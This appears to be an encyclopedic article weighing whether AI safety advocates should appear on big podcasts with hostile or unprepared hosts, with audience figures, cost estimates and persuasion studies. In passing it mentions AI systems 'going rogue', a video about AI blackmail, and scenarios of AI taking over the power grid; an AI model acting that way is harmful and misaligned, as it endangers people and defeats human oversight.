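# Whether AI safety advocates should appear on large podcasts with unsympathetic or unprepared hosts

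## The dispute and the kinds of host it concerns

AI safety advocates argue in public that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe and that governments and companies should act to prevent it. Most worry above all about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. They argue, roughly, that several companies are trying to build AI that outperforms people at almost every task, but nobody yet knows how to make sure that such a system will pursue the goals its builders intended. If it pursues other goals, they say, people may be unable to stop it.

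Advocates disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is and how to prevent it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, holds one of the starkest views. MIRI (2024) called an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments act together to suspend research on the most advanced systems. Many specialists reject the whole argument. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), most AI experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the species, though the newspaper cited no survey to support "most".

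Much of the argument about AI safety now reaches the public through podcasts and video shows. Some of the hosts think the argument is nonsense, some have never thought about it, and some are famous mainly for their politics. Advocates disagree about what to do when such a host invites them. They can accept, decline, pass the invitation to a colleague who would suit the audience better, or ask for a different format, such as a long conversation instead of a debate. The choice always concerns a particular host, guest and format, so a general opinion about publicity settles less than people on either side tend to assume, and someone who favors publicity can still have good reason to decline a given show.

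### Hosts

An unsympathetic host has already rejected the advocate's case and argues against it or ridicules it. One example is Adam Becker, who presents Dreaming Against The Machine, a podcast on hopeful and realistic futures. In *The Myth of AI Doom, with Cal Newport* (2026), Becker and Newport, a computer scientist, discussed where claims of AI doom come from and how to shift the public conversation away from them, so an advocate who went on the show would know Becker's view in advance.

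A host can disagree with AI safety advocates without being unsympathetic in this sense. Hank Green, who presents science videos on YouTube, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leans towards finding it "silly to think AI would kill us". Yet he has interviewed a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book that argues most bluntly that AI threatens human extinction, and he says he takes that view and its rivals seriously.

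An unprepared host may be perfectly friendly but does not know the subject well enough to test or clarify what the guest says. The best-known case is probably the cryptocurrency show *Bankless*, which interviewed the MIRI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky in early 2023. More recently, in June 2026, VladTV, a site that mostly covers hip-hop, entertainment and sport, interviewed the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and published the interview as *AI Has a 99.9% Chance of Wiping Out Humanity*. A host should follow up on such a number by asking how anyone could arrive at it, and why other worried researchers give far lower ones. An interviewer from outside the field might well ask this, but would find it harder to judge the answer.

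Listeners associate a partisan host with one political camp, and appearing on the show may mark a guest as that camp's ally. Steve Bannon, the former adviser to Donald Trump who hosts *War Room*, is plainly partisan, but he shares the concern about AI. Salon's *Summoning the demon* (2025) reports that he has warned his audience about the technology and described Elon Musk and the heads of the leading AI companies as horsemen of the apocalypse. An advocate on *War Room* could expect agreement about the danger, but the difficulty would be how people outside Bannon's audience viewed the association.

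One show can belong to more than one of these types. On 29 April 2026 Megyn Kelly, a conservative commentator and former Fox News presenter, had the technology critic Tristan Harris on her programme. StationLM's podcast index, *AI Existential Risk and Superintelligence*, lists the episode under a title that advertises "the TRUTH About AI Danger" after a segment on James Comey and threats against Trump. Kelly is a partisan host. Her background is in law and television news, so she is probably also unprepared, at least on topics such as nuclear command systems, which the entry lists. The title suggests she was not unsympathetic.

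Other hosts are prepared but unsympathetic. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who present *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, know the literature well and dismiss talk of extinction. They would ask a safety advocate informed questions but give them very little benefit of the doubt.

### Formats

In a one-to-one interview, the guest does most of the talking, and how hard their claims are tested depends entirely on the host. The guest has room to build an argument with several steps, but a careless statement can also go out unchallenged.

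A moderated debate adds an opponent and a moderator who divides the time. The guest must answer points that someone else has chosen, and one side may seem to the audience to win for reasons that have little to do with the argument. The moderator's attitude may matter less than the opponent's. When Yudkowsky met an anonymous "AI lab director" on the podcast *Doom Debates*, the opponent interrupted, yelled and swore.

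On a panel, several guests share the time, and they often agree with one another. Senator Bernie Sanders hosted one in 2026 on the existential threat of AI, and the speakers included Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. The event was friendly to its guests, but in May Bender and Hanna (2026), in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, used video of it as material for their own show and described it as a stop on the senator's "descent into doomerism". Advocates who decline every hostile invitation may still appear on hostile shows in clips, without a chance to reply.

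### From reticence to publicity

For most of the field's history, advocates had a reason to refuse all such invitations because their colleagues frowned on mass publicity. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the field excluded the public by design. Researchers talked to one another, to company executives and to the policymakers they could reach directly, partly because they feared that wider attention would set off a race to build the systems they worried about. They had some evidence for this fear, since Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* brought the idea of extinction by AI to many readers but also helped motivate the founding of OpenAI.

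A second worry was about quality. The reference site AISafety.info traces the old caution to fears of making a bad impression and of drawing "badly aimed mass attention", but concedes that the caution may have gone too far, in its answer to *How can I work on public AI safety outreach?*

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 removed much of the reason for safety researchers to stay silent, because the millions of people who began using it would form opinions about AI whether or not researchers spoke to them. According to the AISafety.info answer, outreach can therefore no longer give the public its first impression of AI, and can only replace that impression with a better or worse one.

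In the spring of 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause, Yudkowsky wrote an essay for *TIME* that called for shutting development down, and a Fox News reporter raised the subject at a White House briefing. Yudkowsky also appeared on a series of podcasts. A reader commenting on *Eliezer on the Lunar Society podcast*, a LessWrong page for one of these interviews, was glad to see him on "a real media blitz tour".

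When MIRI then announced its new leadership, it said that it had moved towards broad public communication during 2023 and that technical research was no longer its top priority. Its staff wrote in MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that the essay and a TED talk that followed "appear to have had a big impact", but they offered no measurement.

In its communications strategy of the same year, MIRI acknowledged that it had tried op-eds, podcasts, and interviews with print and radio journalists and found their effects hard to measure, so it planned to continue with all of them. Its main audience was policymakers, but the public also mattered because elected politicians want to please voters. The role of a talk show was to introduce people to the risk and make them curious enough to seek out a website or book that made the full case. On this view, a podcast appearance can succeed without convincing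 anyone by itself, even if it leaves half the audience puzzled but curious. MIRI also refused to soften its message to gain access, and accepted that some outlets might stop inviting its people as a result.

By 2025 and 2026, AI safety advocates had budgets and staff for publicity. Nate Soares, MIRI's president and Yudkowsky's co-author on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, toured to promote the book. The Future of Life Institute funded 30 media projects through an accelerator that planned to spend $100,000 a month, as The Philadelphia Inquirer reported, and training programmes for online creators appeared. ControlAI, a British campaign group, began paying established YouTube presenters to cover the subject. The videos on its own channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration on someone else's channel drew 1.6 million, so the group depends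 on other people's audiences and on the terms they set for access.

The largest wave so far came in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic. Coxon accused the AI companies of gambling with people's lives, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Two days after the resignation, Pearl (2026) called Coxon "an overnight sensation" in *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*. Mills (2026) had also interviewed him for *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. Coxon had left before his shares vested, which mattered because critics often suspect that alarming talk about AI serves to raise the value of AI companies.

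Coxon had said that he was working with no outside organisation, but *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (2026), a report in Pirate Wires, cited unnamed sources who said that DEY., a public relations firm with many prominent AI safety clients, was booking the interviews. One source claimed that the firm had booked Soares in advance for interviews that would coincide with Coxon's announcement. The next day Smith (2026) repeated the story for the conservative site RedState in *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped*, a headline that treated it as settled. The story remains an allegation, and it has no bearing on whether Coxon's warning is right. But it suggests that when publicity is organised, a hostile outlet can make the organising itself the story. Nobody had to think about that risk in 2023, when advocates mostly answered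 their own email.

### Four positions on accepting

*Keep Making AI Safety News*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong amid the excitement of 2023, takes the most permissive position. It urges AI safety communicators to say yes to any outlet that will have them, and argues that steady coverage matters much more than careful wording or avoiding antagonistic reporters. Its model is Pete Buttigieg, whose willingness to appear anywhere, including Fox News, helped him rise from small-town mayor to cabinet secretary.

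Supporters of this approach believed that even big news stories fade within about a week, so a cause has to keep supplying new ones. They expected newcomers to remember little beyond the claim that AI could kill everyone, so a muddled technical explanation would do little damage. They also thought that repetition would make the claim seem more credible and that one bad interview would be forgotten among the better ones. They made an exception for reporters who had already treated the subject as a joke, whom they saw no point in seeking out. Most of this was guesswork, including their estimate that fewer than a quarter of news pieces would be antagonistic.

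Others would accept only some invitations. A commenter on the 2023 post preferred truth to coverage and warned that interviewers press guests into roles, such as the enemy of the AI companies or the holder of the most extreme version of a view, and that resisting this takes effort. The commenter advised avoiding adversarial journalists and talking to people with a basic respect for argument. AISafety.info applies similar caution to the guests, warning that poor outreach can do net harm and that some people should not attempt it. Anton Leicht, an AI policy commentator, is warier still. He told Transformer that a badly run popular movement could ruin the field's best asset, the credibility of its experts.

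A narrower proposal is to keep certain speakers off the air while others continue to appear. After the *Doom Debates* episode, a LessWrong user posted *Please Be Serious*, urging Yudkowsky to stop appearing in public and stick to writing. MIRI had already said it would like a spokesperson other than Yudkowsky, but its reason was that his time and energy were limited.

All of these people accept that the danger is real and disagree about how best to convey it. Critics outside the movement think such appearances mislead the public no matter who the guest is. Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, holds that working in the AI industry makes people less reliable as commentators on it. By that reasoning, the industry work that got Coxon invited would count against him. Ioan Marc Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, also blames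 the interviewers. He argues that journalists repeated round-number odds of extinction, such as Hubinger's 10% within about ten years, and seldom asked for evidence, while everyday harms from AI went unnoticed. A critic like Jones would want a better-prepared and less sympathetic host rather than a more polished guest.

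## How many people an appearance reaches, and whom

The case for accepting almost any invitation depends on audience size, but the audience a show advertises is always larger than the number of people who hear the guest's argument. An advocate can estimate that smaller number by taking the downloads or views of a typical episode and subtracting the people who leave before the guest makes the argument. Some of those who remain already accept it, so the guest cannot win them over.

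### Audience figures

*The Joe Rogan Experience* ranked first among U.S. podcasts by weekly reach in Edison Research's *The Top 50 Podcasts in the U.S. Q2 2026* (2026), ahead of *Crime Junkie* and *The Daily*. Its host, the comedian and martial arts commentator Joe Rogan, holds long, loose conversations, usually with one guest. *The Diary of a CEO*, Steven Bartlett's interview show, entered the top 20 for the first time in the same ranking.

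Edison Research compiled the ranking by asking 5,006 weekly podcast consumers aged 13 and over which podcasts they had heard or watched in the past seven days. This avoids counting a person twice for using two apps, but the published list gives ranks without audience sizes. Ranks can also change quickly. Megyn Kelly's show fell from 19th to 44th in the quarter when she interviewed Tristan Harris, so a guest relying on the previous list would have overestimated its reach.

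Pew Research Center's *Young Americans' experiences with news* reports that in a March 2025 survey, 57% of American adults had heard of Rogan's show and 12%, or a little over 30 million people, regularly got news from it. Far fewer will hear any one episode. The share who regularly got news from the show was 22% among Republicans and 2% among Democrats, so an advocate who appeared only on Rogan's show would miss nearly all Democrats.

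Downloads and views are harder to interpret than survey answers. A download means an app fetched the file, sometimes automatically, and perhaps nobody played it. A YouTube view means somebody started the video, but the count leaves out everyone who listens in an audio app. Early counts also run low. YouTube tells advertisers that 40% of a video's views come more than a month after release, so a video with 600,000 views after a month would, on that average, end up with about a million.

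The number of views also depends on how the publisher packages a video, including its title, which a guest seldom gets to choose. Drew Spartz, who runs the AI safety channel Species, told an audience of creators that one of his videos had done poorly until he replaced "blackmail" in its title with "murder". The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the video went on to reach 10 million views.

### Who stays, and who is new

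In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Chen and Abramovitch assumed, after talking to creators, that the average view lasts for 33% of a video. A podcaster whose work they had assessed replied that this was about three times too high for long interviews. Viewers watched about 40% of one good 12-minute video on the podcaster's channel, but an average of 12% of its most popular podcasts.

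The difference matters a great deal for a long show like Rogan's. His July 2025 interview with Roman Yampolskiy ran for 134 minutes, according to the online episode guide TheTVDB (*#2345*, 2025). An average viewer would hear about 44 minutes of it at the higher rate and 16 at the lower.

The machine transcript in Speak's *#2345* suggests that Yampolskiy made the core of his case in the first sixteen minutes. He explained that his 99.9% estimate of doom was another way of saying that nobody can forever control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He also described the race between companies and between countries, and compared humanity to squirrels trying to control humans. The conversation later wandered to the idea that reality is a computer simulation.

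An average of 16 minutes doesn't show how many viewers heard the core of the case. Nearly all of them would have if everyone left at that point, but only 12% would have if that share stayed to the end and everyone else left at once. YouTube shows channel owners when viewers leave, so a guest can ask the host.

The number of listeners who are new to the subject also matters. Rogan's regular listeners probably are not new to it, since he brings up AI with everyone from Elon Musk to cage fighters, according to Gizmodo's *Joe Rogan’s Latest Episode Will Make You Question Everything About AI*. A smaller show can reach more newcomers. Janet Oganah, who makes TikTok videos about AI and jobs as JatGPT, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that about 70% of her audience are women and that many of her followers are in East Africa and the African diaspora. These followers might otherwise hear nothing from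 the AI safety community.

### A worked example

The illustrative numbers below compare one appearance on a large general show with one on a specialist show, whose listeners are more patient and already know some of the background. Net persuasion is the share of listeners who move towards the speaker's view minus the share who move away from it.

| | Large general show | Specialist show |
|---|---|---|
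| People who start the episode | 2,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Share who hear the argument | 40% | 70% |
| People who hear the argument | 800,000 | 35,000 |
| Net persuasion | 2 points | 5.5 points |
| Net number moved | 16,000 | 1,925 |

The large show persuades about eight times as many people, on net, as the specialist show, even though the example assumes the specialist show's audience is much more attentive and easier to persuade. The large show does better unless its net persuasion rate falls below about 0.24%, which is the specialist show's 1,925 people divided by the 800,000 who hear the argument on the large show.

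That is a low bar, which explains why people who favor publicity find the decision easy. But net persuasion can be negative. If the guest does badly and it is minus one point, 8,000 more listeners move away from the guest's view than towards it on the large show, compared with 350 on the specialist show. A positive total can also include losses. Two points might mean that 5% of listeners moved towards the guest's view and 3% moved away, which on the large show would be 40,000 people gained and 24,000 lost.

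So anyone who accepts these audience figures but would still refuse the large show has to argue either that net persuasion there would be close to zero or negative, or that the appearance would do harm that the table does not count. Experiments on persuasion help assess the first argument. Looking at who and what is missing from the table helps assess the second.

People who only see excerpts are not counted here, and they may outnumber the audience of the full episode. Gizmodo condensed Yampolskiy's 134 minutes into a four-minute article. It kept his 99.9% estimate and his squirrel comparison, but left out his argument that a safety mechanism would have to work without a single mistake, because a system making a billion decisions a minute would soon reach even a one-in-a-billion error. Readers of such a summary learn what a guest believes but less of why. Net persuasion among them could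 easily differ, even in sign, from net persuasion among people who heard the whole conversation.

The table also counts every listener equally, including a senator's adviser or a colleague who decides afterwards that the speaker is an embarrassment. For an organisation that mainly wants to influence policy, a few such listeners could matter more than the 16,000, and the damage to a speaker's reputation among them could outlast the episode.

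The table also doesn't show how long people stay persuaded. If opinions fade equally fast among both audiences, the comparison doesn't change. If the large show's casual listeners drift back faster, its lead shrinks. But even if the specialist show's listeners all stayed persuaded, the large show would lose its lead only after 88% of the 16,000 people it persuaded had returned to their old view. Most people may forget one podcast among dozens, but then the specialist show's listeners would also forget some of what they heard.

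### What attention costs

ControlAI's figures are the clearest example of how much larger other people's audiences can be than a group's own. Its paid collaboration drew 1.6 million views, about 200 times the roughly 8,000 for all the videos on its own channel. An episode of Hank Green's science show *SciShow* that the group sponsored drew 1.8 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The newspaper gave no prices, so the cost per view can't be calculated from these figures.

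They also do not show how many people heard the argument about extinction. In the *SciShow* video, Green read out a one-sentence statement from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, which calls for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. *Hank Green And The Fantastical Tales of God AIs* (2025), a hostile critique on fromjason.xyz, points out that he left out the word "extinction". Strictly speaking, even an attentive viewer of that passage did not hear the claim that the statement's signatories thought most important.

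In 2025 Chen and Abramovitch tried to put a price on this kind of attention. Chen works at Manifund, a platform that funds AI safety videos, and both wanted a measure that donors could use to compare projects. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

views × length in minutes × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment

The first three terms give the total time people spent watching, and the last three are judgements. The audience weight is 1 for the average person in the world and rises for people with more influence, up to perhaps a billion for a video seen only by the US president. Fidelity measures how well a minute of the video conveys its message compared with a minute from Robert Miles, a long-established presenter of AI safety videos. Alignment measures, from −1 to 1, how closely the message matches what the person doing the calculation wants said.

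On this measure, a good AI safety channel produced about 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. Chen and Abramovitch compare this with about 8 minutes per dollar for paying YouTube to promote a video and 10 for paying people the average world wage to watch. Those two figures are not adjusted for quality, so the comparison favours the channels. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators*, a recruitment page for a programme that Manifund was considering supporting, gives an unadjusted figure of about 120 minutes per dollar for the channels. On this fairer comparison, they still produced about 15 times as many minutes per dollar as advertising.

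These estimates may not be reliable. The podcaster who disputed the watch rates also reported that the estimates had overstated the cost of a set of short videos and understated their viewing time by a factor of ten. With corrected data, the videos' score rose from 18 adjusted minutes per dollar to 389, a roughly twentyfold change that is larger than most of the differences a donor would want to detect. The podcaster also pointed out that the estimates counted all 17 million views on the Future of Life Institute's channel as views of its podcast, which had about a million, and that some podcasts buy advertising to raise their counts.

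Long podcasts did not rank among the most cost-effective options, but those podcasts had production costs that a guest on an established show does not pay. Suppose, again only for illustration, that two million people start a 134-minute interview and watch 12% of it on average, for a total of about 32 million minutes. If the guest's travel, preparation and time cost $10,000, each dollar buys about 3,200 minutes of viewing, before any adjustment for quality. At that price, money is almost never a good reason to decline a large show.

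Minutes are also a poor measure of results if the purpose is to get people to act. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this its main objection but otherwise praises the three quality weights. On the original measure, a listener who phones a legislator after ten minutes counts for less than one who leaves the whole interview playing while cooking dinner.

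### The host as a listener

The host hears the entire argument, can ask about anything unclear, and may go on talking about it for years. If the host comes to share the guest's worry, he or she will repeat some version of it in later episodes without further work by the guest. Those episodes reach many of the same listeners, so they repeat the message more than they spread it to new people. For the same reason, a small show could be worth more than others of its size if a famous host follows it.

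An appearance may also influence the host, as Yampolskiy's may have influenced Joe Rogan. In late September 2026, more than a year after Yampolskiy's visit, Rogan told the comedian Sam Morril, "I think we're in trouble", and worried about AI systems taking over the power grid. West (2026), in *Joe Rogan Issues Terrifying Warning About Future of AI*, presented this as a reaction to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic that month. If so, at least some of the credit for Rogan's concern belongs to Coxon rather than Yampolskiy.

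Rogan was also worried about AI before the interview. *Joe Rogan on AI safety*, a listener's account from June 2025, reports that he discussed AI safety for about 12 minutes of another episode that month and was appalled by a proposed ten-year ban on regulating AI. The listener had thought Rogan agreed with Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who opposed the Biden administration's approach to regulating AI, and was surprised that Rogan did not connect the ban with investors like Andreessen. In the first minute of Yampolskiy's interview a few weeks later, Rogan said he found himself believing people like Yampolskiy, who had so far said little more than thank you. About nine minutes in, according to the transcript from Speak, Rogan said he did not believe people who claim they can control AI. He may well have invited Yampolskiy because he was already alarmed.

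Rogan seems to have kept Yampolskiy's fear of an AI takeover but forgotten his warning that people might surrender control gradually, without ever voting on it. About two weeks before his conversation with Morril, Rogan told the physicist Carlo Rovelli of his "crazy hope" that people would hand government work to AI, perhaps including decisions about war, so that wars would end. In the same conversation he called the prospect of AI taking over horrifying, as Scribner (2026) reported in *Joe Rogan's "crazy" idea for ending all wars*.

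Green's case looks like the opposite. He interviewed Nate Soares for about an hour on his personal channel, and in 2026 he still said he leaned towards thinking the idea that AI would kill everyone was silly. The critic at fromjason.xyz accused Green of gushing over Soares, but also observed that Green kept asking questions Soares did not seem to like or have an answer for. Green followed the interview with the *SciShow* video warning that people had lost control of AI. ControlAI paid for the video, so it is weak evidence of his beliefs, but a host who doubted the conclusion still brought a version of the warning to a very large audience.

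Other things also shaped Green's opinion. Randolph reported in *Hank Green AI controversy raises questions for science communicators* that in August 2026 Green admitted relying heavily on ChatGPT to research his scripts and called his relationship with it "not healthy". Daily use of a chatbot could make someone more or less worried about AI. Green also attributes his doubts to being an optimistic person.

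Nobody can say what Rogan or Green would think now if he had not done his interview. Comparing them does not help much, because they heard different guests and began with different opinions. What Rogan said shortly before his interview suggests that much of his alarm predated it. Without a similar record for Green, we can't tell whether his remark about silliness means that Soares didn't change his mind or that he used to find the idea even sillier.

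## Whether listeners change their minds or harden against the message

No published experiment seems to have measured how much a podcast interview about AI risk persuades listeners on balance. The closest evidence comes from people who answered questions about AI before and after they read an article, watched a news clip or heard a talk. Randomised experiments on politics and health are much better designed but less directly relevant.

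### Before and after a message

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to make the public aware of existential risks, surveyed people before and after they saw news items about AI and human extinction. In its first round, in December 2022, awareness rose among 26% to 64% of participants, depending on the item. In April 2023 it surveyed 350 Americans, 50 for each of seven items. Participants listed three events that might cause human extinction within a century, saw their item, and listed three again. The Observatory counted a participant as more aware if AI entered their list or moved up it.

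An item from The Economist did best, with 52% of participants becoming more aware. Items from CNBC and CNN and Yudkowsky's *TIME* essay each scored 48%, while an article and a video from Fox News scored about 30%. The Observatory suspected that trust explained the gap, since more than 80% of participants had some trust in the higher-scoring outlets, compared with 55% and 62% in the two Fox groups.

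Fifty people are too few to rank the items, so these results can't show that trust matters enough to give advocates a reason to be choosy about shows. The 95% confidence interval runs from 38% to 66% for The Economist and from 17% to 43% for Fox. The gap between the best and worst items was 22 points, but chance alone would produce an average gap of about 19 points even if all seven worked equally well.

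Both Fox items came last, which is slightly better evidence for the trust explanation than one poor score would be. But a second measure, the change in participants' average estimate of the probability of extinction from AI, gave a different order. The largest increase and one of the smallest both came from essays in *TIME*, a trusted magazine. Yudkowsky's essay raised the estimate by 11 points, while Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy's raised it by only about 4. The Fox video raised it by roughly 8 points, about as much as The Economist did.

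A bigger problem is that the study had no comparison group. Participants answered the same question before and after reading about AI and extinction, so their answers may have changed because they guessed what the researchers hoped to hear, or because AI was on their minds. The Observatory did not check whether the new answers lasted. It found that longer articles, and to a lesser degree longer videos, were associated with bigger increases. That might encourage someone considering a two-hour interview, but the Observatory listed podcasts among the formats that nobody had yet tested.

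An event at Harvard in March 2026 was much more like a podcast interview. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, talked with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35, and took audience questions for another 13. Kestin was a prepared host who had collected objections beforehand. One was that language models may be better placed than earlier kinds of AI to interpret human values because they learn from human writing.

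*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports 89 people's estimates, before and after the event, of how likely AI was to cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies went largely unimpeded. Of these people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it, a net persuasion of 26 percentage points. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Among ten self-described experts, nobody raised it and two lowered it.

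The net gain of 26 listeners in every hundred may not carry over to podcasts, though if it did, almost any large one would be worth doing. These people had chosen to spend an evening at a talk with an alarming title, and they arrived with far higher estimates than AI researchers had given in 2023, when the median answer to a very similar question was 5%. About 180 people attended, and 40 of them completed only the first survey. If all 40 had moved away from Soares's view, people who moved away would have outnumbered those who moved towards it, 46 to 29. This assumption is extreme, but it shows how much the result depends on who filled in the second survey. Soares was the speaker and also co-wrote the study, which had no comparison group and no later follow-up.

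The difference between newcomers and experts may be more informative than the overall gain. Wanting to please the speaker would probably push everyone the same way, although newcomers without a settled view might give in more easily. If the difference is real, it is a reason to choose shows whose listeners have heard little about AI risk. It also suggests that not every downward move is a failure, since the two experts may have found Kestin's objections convincing.

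### Awareness since 2022

The Existential Risk Observatory has kept asking new samples of Americans its question about the causes of extinction. Its 2023 post described the first rise, from 6.9% to 12.3%, as "a growth of 178 percent", but the growth was 78%, because the second figure is 178% of the first. Its *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports the later results, from surveys of about 300 people each. The margins of error below are based on that sample size.

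| Survey | Share naming AI among three likely causes | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | ±3 points |
| April 2023 | 12% | ±4 points |
| April 2024 | 15% | ±4 points |
| December 2025 | 24% | ±5 points |
| August 2026 | 34% | ±5 points |

The last rise, of 10 points with a standard error of about 3.7, is too large to attribute to sampling error. The true rise was probably between 3 and 17 points. The Observatory warns that the method is rough and that some participants do not take the questions seriously, but these problems applied to every survey and should affect the trend less than the figure from any one survey.

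Podcasts may have contributed, but nothing in the data connects them to the rise. The Observatory surveyed different people each time and did not report what they had listened to. It guesses that the rise came from faster progress in AI and a summer of news about AI systems going rogue. Coxon's interviews came too late to have contributed, since he resigned in September. Yampolskiy's appearance on Rogan's show falls in the previous interval, between April 2024 and December 2025, but so does the publication of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and much other AI news. In the year after April 2023, when advocates were giving far more interviews than before, the share rose by only 3 points, which could be chance.

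Many more people express concern about the danger when a pollster mentions it. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, while 8% said too slowly.

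An appearance has a different purpose if nearly three quarters of the public already feel some concern, because a guest who spends an hour arguing that there is something to worry about is telling most listeners what they half believe. A reader of the Existential Risk Observatory's December 2025 results made a similar point when the figure was still 24%, saying that the task of raising awareness was "just about accomplished". The Observatory was less satisfied because it thought majority support for regulation aimed specifically at extinction, rather than job losses, was still unlikely.

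Roughly four in ten Americans seem to be concerned about AI when asked but don't think of it when listing what might end humanity. This estimate is rough because it subtracts one survey's result from another's. A guest might still influence these people by explaining why the risk is serious enough to rank above others, or what they could do about it. A survey that only checks whether listeners have heard of the risk would miss both effects.

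### What experiments on other subjects found

A randomised experiment decides by chance who sees or hears something, so that a later difference between the groups can be attributed to it. The experiment most relevant to podcasts tested online creators during the 2024 American election campaign. For *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and encouraged some of them to follow five progressive-minded creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube from August to December. The strongest encouragement was nine quizzes about the creators' videos, worth $20 each, and participants who got them watched about 11 to 15 videos per creator.

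Around the election, participants who had followed progressive creators held policy attitudes about 0.1 standard deviations further left than those of people paid to follow creators who avoided politics. A shift that size would raise support for a progressive policy from 35% to about 39%. Some of the change lasted until January, when these participants were about ten percentage points more inclined to give to liberal than to conservative causes. But they were no more likely to vote, protest or take part in politics in other ways.

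The experiment also shows why a comparison group matters. People who followed only non-political creators became more conservative, although their assigned videos didn't promote conservative views. Chmel and colleagues think the quizzes led these participants to spend more time on social media when right-leaning content was doing well there. Anyone who had only surveyed them before and after would have attributed the change to the cooking or comedy videos.

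Creators who seldom discussed politics had about as much effect on policy views as those who discussed it constantly, and so probably more effect per political video. Participants also trusted the creators who seldom discussed politics more. This favours accepting invitations from general-interest shows over political ones. The effects also seemed larger among viewers who started out disagreeing, which is encouraging for anyone invited to speak to a sceptical audience. But viewers had come to know these creators over months, whereas a guest is a stranger. Listeners may extend their trust in the host to the guest only if the host appears to take the guest seriously.

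Political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested a more hostile pairing of audience and message by paying regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN. They recruited 763 viewers, most of them strongly conservative, and offered about 40% of them, chosen at random, $15 an hour to switch (Lempinen, 2022, *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too*). The paid group averaged 5.8 hours of CNN a week for nearly four weeks in September 2020.

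Compared with the others, they became more supportive of voting by mail, more critical of Trump, and more likely to agree that Fox would not report a mistake he made. Their views on policing, climate change and race hardly moved. The viewers seem to have accepted facts that Fox had left out without changing the values they used to judge those facts. Two months later, most were watching Fox again and their opinions had returned to what they were before.

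An advocate on a podcast gets far less time than the 20-odd hours these viewers spent with CNN, so the effect of one interview could well be smaller and fade faster. How long it lasts depends much on what people hear next. The Fox viewers returned to a channel that contradicted what they had learned, but a podcast listener in late 2026 returns to steady, alarming news about AI. That news might make the effect last. It would also alarm people who never heard the interview, which would shrink the difference between them and the listeners even if no listener had changed back.

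Researchers have also run randomised trials of podcasts, but on health. *Effects of the Informed Health Choices podcast on the ability of parents* (Semakula, Nsangi and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial in Uganda that assigned 675 parents to hear either a podcast on how to judge claims about medical treatments or ordinary health announcements. Research assistants visited every week for seven to ten weeks and played two episodes each time. The podcast group improved a great deal at first. After a year, the group still scored 6.7 percentage points higher on a test than the comparison group, but it had lost about 29% of the skill measured at the end of the series.

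In the United States, Mora Ringle and Jensen-Doss ran a trial with 250 parents, reported in *A Critical Health Literacy Podcast to Counter Health Misinformation at Scale*. Half heard a single 32-minute version of the podcast, and half heard a mindfulness recording of similar length. The parents who heard the health podcast answered about two and a half more questions correctly out of 21, but they took the test straight after listening and could not skip ahead in the recording. Both trials show that people can learn from a podcast, and the Ugandan trial shows that they retain some of what they learn. But learning to question a claim about herbal medicine is very different from accepting that AI might kill everyone, and a listener who had learned to distrust experts' unsupported opinions might ask Soares harder questions.

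The only strong evidence on Joe Rogan's show comes from *The Joe Rogan Effect* (Ash, Galletta and colleagues, 2026). The researchers could not assign people to listen, so they used Rogan's role as a commentator for the Ultimate Fighting Championship (UFC), a mixed martial arts league. When the UFC holds an event in a county, young men there search for and listen to Rogan more. The researchers compared how young men voted in primary elections after such events with how young women and older people did.

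In the 2016 and 2020 primaries, when Rogan favoured Bernie Sanders, a local UFC event moved young men about 1.5 percentage points away from the Republican primary relative to the comparison groups. In 2024, when he favoured Trump, a local event moved them about 2.5 points towards it. Trump has close ties to the UFC, so events might win him votes without Rogan, but that would not explain the earlier shift towards Sanders's party.

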